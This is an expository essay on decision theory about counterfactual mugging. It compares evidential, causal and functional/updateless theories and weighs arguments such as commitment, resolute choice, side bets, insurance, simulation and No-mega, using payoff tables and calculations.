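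Write *D* for the decision, *R* for the decision rule and *U* for the payoff. The expression do(*D* = *d*) means that you set the decision to *d* from outside, without changing anything that causes it. The three theories then choose by maximizing different expected values:

- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, observation]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observation]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(*R* = *r*)]

FDT differs from CDT in three ways. It selects a rule, it does not condition on the observation, and it uses a notion of causation on which changing your rule changes every instance of the same algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act must make both of the first two changes. Selecting a rule while still conditioning on the observation does not achieve this.

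Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but the claim is easy to check for counterfactual mugging. Let *f* be the probability that Omega forecasts payment, in the case where the agent treats the forecast as fixed. With a perfect predictor, the expected payoffs are:

| What the agent selects | Does it condition on tails? | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act, with the forecast held fixed | Yes | −$100 | $0 |
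| A rule | Yes | −$100 | $0 |
| An act, with the forecast held fixed | No | $5,000 × *f* − $50 | $5,000 × *f* |
| A rule | No | $4,950 | $0 |

Given tails, the policy "pay" is still worth −$100, because the forecast it changes matters only on heads. Ignoring the observation isn't enough to make paying better either, at least for an agent that reasons causally about its act (third row). Such an agent still cares about the heads outcome but doesn't believe that paying would make the prize more likely, so refusing comes out $50 ahead. Paying comes out ahead only in the last row.

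This is also why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection". They classify theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they update. In the problem with transparent boxes, all three kinds take both boxes if they update and one box if they don't. FDT therefore takes one box because it is updateless, not because of its unusual notion of causation. The table above gives the same result for counterfactual mugging, provided that the forecast depends on the agent's rule.

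The notion of causation matters in other cases, such as when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. In those cases, FDT still has to work out from evidence what depends on an algorithm's output. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it needs only the statistical connections between rules and outcomes, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute.

### The predictor as a sample of your choice

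Game theorists have another way to represent the same structure, without a predictor. It starts from the question of what Omega predicts if you toss your own coin to decide whether to pay. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* considers three answers. Omega might learn the odds, make a fresh random draw with the same odds, or foresee how your coin would land.

The post favours the fresh draw. If Omega learns the odds, it can follow rules that leave you with no best policy. Suppose it gives you the prize on heads unless you are *certain* to refuse on tails. If you would pay with probability *x*, your prior value is $5,000 − $50 × *x* when *x* is above zero, but $0 when *x* is zero. A smaller positive *x* is always better, and there is no smallest one. Foreseeing your coin avoids this but requires Omega to predict every source of randomness you might use, as well as your reasoning.

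With a fresh draw, Omega in effect puts the question to you and records the answer. You can draw this as a game with one player. In game theory, an *information set* is a group of points in a game that a player cannot tell apart, so that her strategy must be the same at each of them. Counterfactual mugging has one information set with two points:

- On tails, you answer Omega's actual request. Answering "pay" costs you $100.
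- On heads, Omega samples your answer. Answering "pay" earns you $10,000.

If you pay with probability *x*, the prior value is

0.5 × *x* × (−$100) + 0.5 × *x* × $10,000 = $4,950 × *x*.

This rises steadily with *x*, so the best policy is to pay for certain. Randomizing gives you only part of the gain.

Readers of the post questioned its reasons for preferring the fresh draw. One asked why a decision theory must supply a best option in every problem rather than just rank the available options. Others thought that all three kinds of predictor were legitimate and that the choice among them depends on what the predictor can do. The author replied that sampling fits the rest of game theory, where players may have private randomness, and that a predictor could learn your odds approximately by sampling several times. These are reasons of convenience, but the choice makes little difference in counterfactual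 mugging, because a predictor that foresaw your coin would lead to the same answer.

In the original story, you know that the coin landed tails. A person who refuses to pay will consider this knowledge essential, because it makes paying look pointless. The one-player game leaves it out. At the game's single information set, you can't tell whether you are answering a real request or supplying a sample. The game therefore gives the correct prior value, but it does so by assuming that you don't know how the coin landed.

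### A card game without an offer

In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice's card is High or Low with equal probability whatever her habits are, but what she loses with a High card depends on what she would have done with a Low one. The payoffs are linked in this way even though nobody makes Alice an offer or rewards her for a choice she didn't face.

Bob's penalties make this work. If he states probability *p* that the card is High, he loses (1 − *p*)² dollars when it is High and *p*² when it is Low. Suppose his true belief is *q*. His expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = *q*, so he does best by being honest. Alice has four policies:

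| Alice's policy | Loss with High | Loss with Low | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only Low cards | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show only High cards | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Always show the card | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |

Every policy except always hiding reveals the card to Bob, and Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as one about keeping secrets.

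Alice also loses more on average if she shows Low cards only occasionally than if she never shows them. Suppose she never shows a High card but shows a Low one with probability *s*. Bob then assigns probability 1/(2 − *s*) to a hidden card being High, and her average loss is 1/(2 × (2 − *s*)) dollars. This is 25 cents if she never shows Low cards, about 33 cents if she shows them half the time, and 50 cents if she always shows them.

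This result depends on the squared penalty. If Alice lost *p* dollars instead of *p*², she would lose 50 cents on average under all four policies, so secrecy would not help her. With the squared penalty, secrecy makes her lose 25 cents in both cases instead of a dollar in one and nothing in the other.

Bob's insight into Alice matters just as much. Suppose he knew nothing about her habits and stated a probability of 0.5 for any hidden card. What she would do with a Low card would then no longer affect her loss with a High one. If she showed only Low cards, she would lose nothing with a Low card and 25 cents with a High one, an average of 12.5 cents. That is better than always hiding, so she should show a Low card whether she chooses by policy or by act.

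## Should you pay once you know the coin landed tails?

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that, before the toss, a policy of paying had the higher expected value and he would have chosen it. He refuses because the toss is over and he wants to keep his $100. There are several arguments for paying even then, but some work only if he already accepts that he should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

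### You would have bound yourself to pay

The most common argument starts from what you would have done with advance notice:

1. If you had known about the game before Omega made its prediction, you would have bound yourself to pay on tails.
2. You should now do whatever you would have bound yourself to do.
3. So you should pay.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise, which even a CDT agent accepts. People usually object to the second, on the grounds that a reason to have made a commitment is not a reason to act as though you had made it. The contract in Nesov's post gives you a reason to pay because refusing would cost you $1,000, but there is no penalty for ignoring a contract that you would have signed but didn't.

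Chris Leong, who has written several forum posts about counterfactual mugging, contrasts it with Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, you would like to have committed yourself to taking one box, and if you act as though you had, you get the million. In counterfactual mugging, once you know the coin landed tails, you would rather not have committed yourself to paying, and you can refuse and find that no commitment bound you.

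Defenders of paying respond by appealing to reflective consistency. A CDT or EDT agent that expected to face such problems would rewrite itself to pay. The rewritten agent still favours paying when Omega asks, so it does not want to change back.

One defender compares a CDT agent to someone planning a trip to the shops. You might plan to go and then change your mind on learning that the shop is closed. But it would be strange to think now that you should go *even if it is closed*, and then turn back on learning that it is. Similarly, a CDT agent thinks before the prediction that it should pay if the coin lands tails, but thinks that it shouldn't once the coin does land tails.

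Leong accepts this reasoning for future muggings. But in Nesov's story, Omega is already asking for the money, and you had no earlier chance to rewrite yourself. The defender replied that no agent starts from nothing, and that an agent that is still learning may refuse a few muggings as long as it eventually stops refusing. Leong pointed out that if there is only one mugging, this means you may refuse it. He also doubted that self-consistency could justify a much larger sacrifice, such as losing a hand because the same policy would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads.

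*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) supports Leong on this point. The post uses "Son of X" for an agent that started with theory X and rewrote itself to keep the commitments X would have endorsed at that moment. If Omega asks for the money before the rewrite, becoming Son of X gives you no reason to pay.

The original theory also still matters after the rewrite. Suppose Omega asks you to pay after you have rewritten yourself, but tells you that it made its prediction before the rewrite. Son of CDT refuses, because the rewrite cannot have caused an earlier prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because the rewrite is evidence of what Omega predicted.

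A more recent post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, proposes that readers commit now, before they meet any predictor, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. This covers even games they have never heard of. The post also plays down the problem of timing, arguing that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter.

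The post is partly a response to critics such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and called FDT's recommendations "insane" in several related problems. It proposes keeping the behaviour but dropping the claim that it is rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how to make your future self depart from them. On this view, someone who has made the general commitment will pay Omega, but someone who hasn't can refuse without reasoning incorrectly.

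### Binding and resolute choice

Philosophers were already debating whether the ability to bind yourself should affect how we judge a decision theory. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss several cases in which a series of sensible choices ends in disaster.

In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve at shorter and shorter intervals and finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

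Taking any given piece leaves Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself, she could take only the first ten pieces, which would be worth about 0.999.

Arntzenius and colleagues do not conclude that Eve is irrational. People face individual decisions at particular times, so a rule that condemned a sequence of individually rational choices would have "no motivational force". On their view, the ability to bind yourself is extremely useful, but lacking it is not irrational.

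Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Under this principle, counterfactual mugging would not count against CDT either, because a CDT agent that could bind itself in time would do so and collect the $4,950 on average.

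Meacham argues that we should reject the principle. He compares it with an earlier defence of decision theories that relied on *mixed acts*, in which an agent picks among its options at random, and he finds similar problems in both. If he is right, defenders of CDT cannot blame its poor results in counterfactual mugging on the agent's lack of a way to commit.

But rejecting the Binding Principle doesn't commit you to paying Omega. Eve ends up worse off than she needed to be in the same situation where she makes her choices, whereas a person who refuses Omega on tails ends up $100 better off than if he had paid. So you could think that Eve's case exposes a fault in standard decision theory and still see no fault in his refusal.

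Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding". In the first, an agent has extra options, each of which leads directly to the result of a complete plan. Nesov's contract comes close to this. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out any plan she has made. Willpower alone would not improve the results of an agent who follows standard decision theory. If her plan agrees with the theory, she would have followed it anyway, and if it doesn't, she has to abandon the theory to carry it out.

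Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990) does abandon it. A resolute chooser follows through on her plan even when a step now looks harmful. She would pay Omega if she had planned to before the toss, and she would consider this rational. In Nesov's story, though, you learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you have no plan to follow.

For the theory to imply that you should pay, it would have to cover plans that you *would have* made. Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, does. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* sums it up as doing what you would have bound yourself to do. But that is the second premise of the original argument, so it will persuade someone who refuses to pay only if he already accepts something very close to policy-level choice.

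### Payers do better on average

Another argument appeals directly to the money:

1. If one way of choosing has a higher average payoff than another, you should choose in that way.
2. Payers receive $4,950 on average, and refusers receive nothing.
3. So you should pay.

Leong objects that it is circular to justify paying by the average gain of $4,950. The dispute is about whether the heads outcome should count for someone who knows the coin landed tails, and the average already assumes that it should by giving that outcome a weight of one half.

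*Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" updatelessness. In all-upside problems, an agent that decides from its earlier point of view receives the benefit itself. Counterfactual mugging requires the mixed-upside kind, because the benefit goes to other possible selves, whom the agent no longer believes in by the time it has to pay. Whether paying has the higher expected value then depends entirely on the agent's prior.

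In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists have to explain why one-boxers aren't wiser even though they end up richer. Their standard explanation, which Meacham finds unsatisfying, is that a good predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding irrationality. Someone who refuses to pay Omega on tails needs no such explanation, because nobody gets richer by paying once the coin has landed tails.

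Defenders reply to the charge of circularity that anyone reading about counterfactual mugging is thinking ahead about a type of situation in which both results are possible. Decision theory, they say, is meant to guide that person's later choices, and without the heads outcome the problem would just be a stranger asking you for $100. Leong answers that the story needs heads only as something that *could have* happened, and that defining decision theory as advice for your future self settles the dispute by definition. The defenders' reply gives readers who have not met Omega a good reason to become payers, but it doesn't give someone Omega has already asked a reason to pay.

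You might also pay because you care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an EDT or TDT agent with such preferences could pay without first rewriting itself. The EDT agent would see paying as good news about the heads world, and the TDT agent would see it as a choice its decision procedure also makes there. An orthodox CDT agent would still refuse, because paying after tails has no effect in the heads world.

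This argument doesn't presuppose policy-level choice, but it needs an unusual preference. Leong asks why anyone should care about something that didn't happen. An agent that cares only about the outcomes it might actually be in seems consistent. The preference would also be harder to defend if Omega used an unknown digit of π instead of a coin. Once you learn the digit, you know that a world with a different digit is impossible, and *Disentangling four motivations* argues that preferences about such worlds are nonsensical.

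Someone who leans towards refusing might also pay as a precaution. Suppose that you give policy-level choice a 2% chance of being correct. If it is correct, paying is worth $4,950, and if it isn't, paying costs you $100. The expected value of paying is then

0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1.

The calculation assumes you can weigh the two theories' valuations against each other in dollars. Leong thinks this kind of caution makes sense for someone who really meets Omega, but that it doesn't help explain what a good decision is.

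### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and the forum writer cousin_it independently found a game in which payers come out ahead whichever way the coin lands. As *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes the original version, Omega tosses a coin and tells you the result. On either result, it asks you for $100. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the *opposite* result. With a perfect predictor, the four policies have these payoffs:

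| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 |

The argument from this game doesn't need an average:

1. Someone who considers only the result he has seen will refuse, because his $100 has no effect on a prize that depends on what he would have done on the other result.
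2. If he reasons this way on both results, he gets nothing however the coin lands.
3. Someone who pays on both results gets $9,900 however the coin lands.
4. A way of choosing is faulty if another way would have left you better off on every result.
5. So it is a fault to consider only the result you have seen.

cousin_it added that he could think of no situation in which the opposite happens and an agent that ignores the other result is certain to get more. Leong had been sceptical about paying in counterfactual mugging until he came across this argument.

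One reader thought he could do better than $9,900. If he sees heads, he can refuse to pay and still be someone who would have paid on tails, and Omega will give him $10,000. Leong replied that he cannot pick this policy after seeing the coin. On tails, the same reasoning would lead him to refuse and be someone who would have paid on heads, so he would refuse on both results and get nothing. He could adopt "pay only on tails" in advance, but he would then lose $100 half the time.

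Leong's refined version replaces the prize with a penalty. Omega predicts what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, seals the prediction in an envelope, and asks you for $1. If Omega predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. A sceptical reader said that he would refuse, since the punishment depended on a version of him that didn't exist. Another reader answered that the damage would be real, because Omega would correctly predict the sceptic's refusal on the other result and punish him in his actual situation.

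#### Correlated choices

A stronger objection is that you should pay in this game, but for a reason unrelated to updatelessness. Your choices on heads and tails come from the same way of thinking. If you pay now, you would very probably have paid on the other result too, so you can expect Omega to give you the $10,000.

The critic who raised this objection compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose one copy is in a green room and the other in a blue one. The colour shouldn't affect what they choose, so each can expect the other to do the same as itself. The result of the coin toss is like the colour of the room.

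An EDT agent can therefore pay after updating on the coin. Let *a* be its probability that it would have paid on the other result, given that it pays now, and let *b* be the same probability given that it refuses now. Paying is better when

*a* × $10,000 − $100 > *b* × $10,000,

that is, when *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point. The agent expects to receive the money itself, in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the only gain from paying would have been on heads, so the two games support paying for different reasons.

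Leong accepted this objection but suggested a way around it. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone who pays on both results gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, which is still far better than nothing. But the two requests are no longer the same, so an agent that would pay $100 on heads can't conclude from consistency alone that it would also pay $200 on tails. It might have to compare complete policies.

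The change helps less than it seems to. To pay after seeing tails, an EDT agent needs the difference between *a* and *b* to exceed two percentage points instead of one. Most people who would hand over $100 in the hope of $10,000 would probably hand over $200 too. Even a fairly loose connection between the two choices would therefore be enough for the agent to pay, so Leong's reply succeeds only if the choices are almost independent.

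Suppose that they are. Then an EDT agent that updates on the coin refuses whichever way it lands and gets nothing, when it could have had at least $9,800. This counts against considering only the result you have seen, but it may not persuade a causal decision theorist, who already accepts that two players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can each choose rationally and both end up worse off.

Even if she concedes here, she can still refuse in counterfactual mugging. The argument's fourth premise counts against a way of choosing only if another would have been better on *every* result. In counterfactual mugging, payers do better than refusers on heads but $100 worse on tails, so the premise doesn't count against refusing.

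### A side bet on the coin

cousin_it also found a way to make payers better off on both results in counterfactual mugging itself. Suppose that you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. A payer bets $5,050 on tails, and a refuser doesn't bet.

| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Payer with the bet | $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 | $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 |
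| Refuser without a bet | $0 | $0 |

A refuser can't catch up by betting as well. If he bets *X* dollars on heads, he gains *X* if the coin lands heads and loses *X* if it lands tails. The payer can then bet *X* − $5,050 on heads, where a negative figure means a bet on tails. She ends with $4,950 + *X* if the coin lands heads and $4,950 − *X* if it lands tails, $4,950 more than the refuser either way.

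No bet at even odds can put the refuser ahead of the payer on both heads and tails. Such a bet moves money between the two results without changing their total. The payer's two results always add up to $9,900 and the refuser's to zero, so the payer must be ahead on at least one of them.

Leong objects that you couldn't have placed the bet, because you didn't know about the game until after the toss. If you had known, you could have committed yourself to paying.

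Even if you placed the bet, choosing act by act still leads you to refuse when the coin lands tails. You have already won $5,050 when Omega asks for $100, so you end with $4,950 if you pay and $5,050 if you refuse. The bet does turn an average gain into a certain one for people whose policy is to pay, which may impress someone who distrusts averages.

### Insurance

Paying Omega can look more familiar if you compare it with insurance. A forum commenter imagined an insurer who arrives at the end of a safe year and asks for $1,000. Had your house been going to burn down, he explains, he would have given you $300,000, but only if you were willing to pay him $1,000 in every safe year. The argument from insurance runs as follows:

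1. It is reasonable to buy insurance, and people whose houses don't burn down don't regret having bought it.
2. They paid for a benefit that they would have received only if things had gone differently.
3. A person who pays Omega does the same.
4. So it is reasonable to pay Omega.

With these figures, the arrangement has a positive expected value beforehand if the chance of a fire is more than 1 in 301. You can't be insured only in the years when your house burns down, just as you can't be a payer only when the coin lands heads. The commenter imagined an uninsured man who loses his house and then offers the insurer a month's premium, hoping it will pay his claim.

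Nesov replied that when you buy insurance, you still believe there is a small chance your house will burn down, so you are acting on your current beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, you already know that the coin landed tails, so following the argument for paying means acting on probabilities you no longer hold.

The commenter answered that the same is true of insurance, because you don't regret buying it after a safe year. But another reader said he doesn't regret buying insurance because it was the best choice given what he knew at the time. If he had known that nothing would go wrong, he wouldn't have bought it.

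That reader's explanation is the better one. Real insurers collect the premium before anyone knows whether there will be a fire, so they don't have to predict who would be willing to pay after a safe year. Omega is more like the imaginary insurer who comes to collect at the end of the year, and whether you should pay that insurer is just as disputed. The comparison makes it easier to see why the policy of paying is attractive beforehand, but it doesn't give someone who refuses after tails a new reason to pay.

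### You might be the simulation

The last argument leaves updating alone and questions whether you really know that the coin landed tails. It resembles Neal's reason for taking one box when the predictor simulates your thoughts:

1. On heads, Omega predicts your choice by running a conscious simulation of you, in which it says that the coin landed tails and asks for $100.
2. You can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person.
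3. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real person $10,000.
4. You care about the real person's money as if it were your own.
5. So you should pay.

If you think you are equally likely to be the real person or the predictor's simulation, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This matches the expected value calculated before the coin toss, but you can reach it without ignoring anything you have learned. Even a CDT agent that had no chance to commit in advance could accept this reasoning.

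But each premise can be questioned. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that the argument subtly changes the problem, because Omega is no longer completely honest if it tells the simulation that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads. A simulation simplified to save computation might also choose differently from the real person. And Omega could learn what it needs from a simulation with different goals. To predict an agent that wants paperclips, it could simulate one that reasons the same way but wants staplers, and neither agent would care about helping the other.

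#### Two simulations and a bad bet

Another test of the argument changes the stakes and the number of simulations. Suppose that Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives payers only $100 on heads. The policy of paying now has a prior value of

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50,

so you should refuse. But suppose that Omega runs two simulations on heads. You might then give yourself a probability of 2/3 of being a simulation, and calculate the value of paying as

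2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

This recommends paying, even though anyone who did so repeatedly would lose 50 cents per game on average.

A defender of the simulation argument replied that the calculation counts the same $100 twice. Two simulations pay, but the real person receives only one reward. If each simulation gets credit for half of it, the value of paying becomes

2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ −$0.33,

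and the recommendation is to refuse. Dividing the reward in this way works for any number of simulations. With *n* of them, the value of paying is ($100 − $101)/(*n* + 1), which is always negative, as the prior value is.

But a CDT agent needs a reason to divide the credit. Suppose Omega gives the reward only if both simulations pay. If you are one of them and the other is going to pay, your payment makes the full $100 difference. You would divide the credit to make your answer agree with the policy's value. That is sensible if you already think the policy's value should settle the matter, but the simulation argument was supposed to persuade people who don't.

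#### Predictions without simulations

Omega may not need to simulate you, since it could predict your answer by reading your code or relying on statistical evidence. The simulation argument gives you a reason to pay only if you think you might be a simulation whose answer affects the prize.

A case from the same forum discussion shows how much this matters. Omega makes a perfect prediction without creating a conscious copy of you. If the coin lands heads, your friend Bill creates a conscious copy of you and gives it the exact experience of Omega asking for the money. Bill has no money and no influence on Omega. You can't tell whether you are the real person or Bill's copy.

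The defender of the simulation argument said he wouldn't pay in this case. He reasoned that he has a one-half chance of being the real person and losing $100, and a one-half chance of being a copy whose payment causes nothing, so paying has an expected value of −$50. The critic replied that if you are the copy and you pay, the real person is certain to receive the prize, because a perfect Omega must have predicted the same answer. The defender wasn't comfortable reasoning about a perfect predictor, and admitted that he wasn't fully convinced by the arguments for one-boxing unless he knew how Omega worked.

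Their disagreement is the same one that CDT and its rivals have over Newcomb's problem. So whether you should pay depends both on whether you might be a copy and on whether you think like a causal decision theorist about what the copy's payment achieves.

*Disentangling four motivations* draws a different lesson from such difficulties. It presents avoiding *anthropic reasoning*, the study of what you should infer from your own existence and position, as the most compelling motive for UDT. Anthropic reasoning includes assigning probabilities to which of several copies you are, and some combinations of anthropic and decision theories accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. UDT assigns value to policies without asking which copy you are. The post leaves open whether theories that update could be repaired, and how updateless someone who gives up anthropic reasoning should be.

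## What you must believe about the offers that would otherwise have been made

Every calculation in favour of paying Omega gives the heads outcome a weight of one half. That weight is right only if Omega would have played the same game had the coin landed heads. If Omega decided to ask you for $100 only after the coin had landed tails, nobody would have received a prize on heads, and the policy of paying would have an expected value of −$50 before the toss.

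### Omega may know the result but must not use it

One comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* points out that Omega may know how the coin will land before it makes the bet, as long as heads and tails were equally likely as far as you knew. Omega could even tell you that it won't toss the coin for another thousand years, but that it has foreseen tails and wants the $100 now. A reply adds that Omega's decision to make the bet must not have depended on its advance knowledge of the coin, although whether it asks you for money does depend on the coin. Yudkowsky's version includes this condition, because his Omega settles the terms before the toss.

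Omega's honesty doesn't guarantee that it would have made the same offer if it had foreseen heads. Suppose a predictor promises you $10,000 if the coin lands heads, but only because it foresees tails and knows it will never have to pay. It hasn't lied, because it would keep the promise, but if it had foreseen heads it would have made no promise. "I would have given you $10,000" is then true if you keep the promise fixed and imagine the coin landing heads, but false if you ask what the predictor would have done on foreseeing heads, which is what the prior value of paying depends on.

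Readers also wondered why Omega would bet at all if it can predict everything. One answered that Omega doesn't seem to mind giving money away, since it leaves boxes with millions of dollars lying around, and that you can ignore its intentions and work out which choice wins you the most. This is reasonable if the story guarantees that Omega would have played the game whichever way the coin landed. Without that guarantee, Omega's intentions are among the best evidence you have about whether it would have.

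### The opportunist

The following example does not come from the literature. Suppose there are two kinds of predictor. A *committed* predictor decides to play before the toss, forecasts perfectly and pays on heads as promised. An *opportunist* waits for the result. On heads it does nothing, and on tails it tells you the same story as a committed predictor would and asks for $100. Let *c* be your probability, before the toss, that the predictor is committed.

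| | A payer's result on heads | A payer's result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Committed predictor (probability *c*) | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Opportunist (probability 1 − *c*) | $0 | −$100 |

The prior value of paying is

0.5 × *c* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000 × *c* − $50.

Refusing has an expected value of zero, so paying is the better policy only if *c* is above 1%. With Yudkowsky's sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1%. If the committed predictor has accuracy *p*, a payer expects to get $5,000 × *c* × (2*p* − 1) − $50 more than a refuser, so at 90% accuracy *c* must exceed 1.25%.

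Both kinds of predictor ask whenever the coin lands tails, so Omega's request is no evidence about which kind you have met, and *c* is the same after the request as before it. Someone who updates and someone who doesn't will therefore agree about *c*, though they still disagree about paying.

The request does become evidence if opportunists ask less often. Suppose an opportunist approaches only a fraction *a* of the people whose coins land tails. Once the predictor has asked you, the probability that it is committed rises to

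*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*).

The policy of paying has a positive prior value exactly when this updated probability is above 1%. For example, if *c* is 0.5% and *a* is one quarter, the updated probability is about 2% and the prior value of paying is about $12. An updateless agent also concludes that it should pay, without revising *c*, because a payer rarely loses money to an opportunist that rarely asks for it.

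The probability of the other offer matters even when everyone is sincere. A defender of paying asked readers to imagine Omega saying that it would have given them $10,000, except that it had simulated asking them for $100 and they had refused. They would certainly wish they had been payers. Another reader reversed the sums, so that Omega would have given you $100 if you were someone who would hand over $10,000. You would again regret missing the prize, but that regret is no evidence of how likely the prize was, and if a fair coin decides between the two, the policy is worth −$4,950 on average. A further reply explained that the policy's value depends on how often Omega does each. If it asks for the $10,000 only once in a billion cases and otherwise pays the $100, being willing to hand over the $10,000 is worth almost $100.

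### No-mega

Caspian, a participant in the thread, invented a being called No-mega that rewards the opposite policy. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega. It predicts what you would have done if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. It doesn't ask you for anything or offer you a choice.

Now suppose you have a magic box with a number *q* written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability *q*. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. You may commit yourself to a policy before you open the box. With perfect predictors, the two policies are worth:

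- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − *q*) × $4,950
- Refuse Omega if asked: *q* × $10,000

Paying is better when *q* is below 4,950/14,950, about 0.331. A reader in the thread got 9/29, about 0.310, because he counted the payment as a tenth of the prize. The threshold is below one half because No-mega rewards every refuser it meets, while Omega rewards a payer only on heads. If Omega and No-mega are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 on average and paying only $2,475.

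One reply was that you may think Omega and No-mega are equally likely before you meet either, but once Omega is standing in front of you, its probability is about 1 and No-mega's is still close to zero. An objector answered that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update.

The objector is right about the case of the box. Let *q* be 0.5, and suppose that Omega comes out and the coin lands tails. You know from seeing Omega that No-mega won't give you $10,000, and you know from the coin that Omega won't either. A person who pays sets aside what she learned from the coin. She can't then rely on what she learned from seeing Omega without a reason for treating the two differently.

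Another defender argued that "I see Omega" is much more probable than "I see Omega, and No-mega is also watching", so your decision should mostly depend on Omega. This would be true if No-mega acted only in worlds where Omega appears. But Caspian's No-mega predicts your answer to a request that Omega may never make, and it can reward you in a world without Omega. One participant withdrew the assumption because, when someone models you counterfactually, your response to a situation can have effects even if the situation never occurs.

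The reply does work for Nesov's original problem, though for a different reason. Nesov describes one game with one coin, and a prior that contains only this game gives No-mega a probability of zero. Adding No-mega changes the problem, just as changing the prize would, so it doesn't reveal a mistake in the original calculation. As one commenter put it, whether you should accept a decision theory doesn't depend much on which superintelligences you meet.

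A real person who has met neither being doesn't know *q*, and could just as easily imagine a reversed No-mega, which rewards people who would have paid Omega. Suppose No-mega and its reverse each have probability *q*, and Omega has the remaining 1 − 2*q*. The rewards from the two No-megas cancel, and paying has the higher expected value by (1 − 2*q*) × $4,950. If you have no reason to think one No-mega more likely than the other, you can ignore both. One reader didn't expect to meet any of these beings, but couldn't rule out fallible human equivalents, and preferred not to commit himself either way. Nesov's condition for paying is narrower than this reader feared, since it covers only the situation Nesov described, not every stranger who asks for $100.

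#### What the predicted person knows

In his reply to Caspian, Yudkowsky said he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. So he would get the $10,000 if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, but not if it predicted what he would do without that knowledge.

This makes sense once you remember that a policy assigns an act to each observation. "Omega asks me for $100, and I have heard of No-mega" is one observation, and "Omega asks me for $100, and I have never heard of No-mega" is another. Suppose that Omega deals only with people who have never heard of No-mega, while No-mega predicts the answer of someone who has. You could then pay if you haven't heard of No-mega and refuse if you have. This policy has a prior value of

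(1 − *q*) × $4,950 + *q* × $10,000,

which is $7,475 when *q* is 0.5. You collect from both beings, because they are interested in your responses to different observations.

With the magic box, you know about both beings before either comes out, so both predictions can be about the same observation. You then have to choose between their rewards, and the threshold of 0.331 applies. Yudkowsky's point therefore settles some versions of the case but not this one.

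Defenders of paying treat what you would do on meeting Omega and what you should now commit to doing as one question, and the two still have the same answer if No-megas are common enough. Another reader thought No-mega separates them, because a commitment to pay could then lose you money. But No-mega also gives nothing to people who made no commitment and would have decided to pay on the spot, so if No-megas are common enough, you should avoid being a payer of either kind.

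### From which state of knowledge should you judge the policy?

The argument about No-mega depends on what your prior contains, and the coin raises the same difficulty. MBlume, who defended paying in the original thread, proposed doing whatever your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. But he soon realized that with perfect knowledge, your past self would have known the coin would land tails.

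As a repair, he proposed that you should act on a commitment if your past self could have learned some true fact that would have led him to make it. "Omega is going to play this game with me" is such a fact, and it would lead him to commit to paying. But "Omega is going to play this game with me, and the coin will land tails" is also true, and would lead him to commit to refusing. Another reader thought the most natural choice was the information he actually has when Omega asks, which would lead him to refuse.

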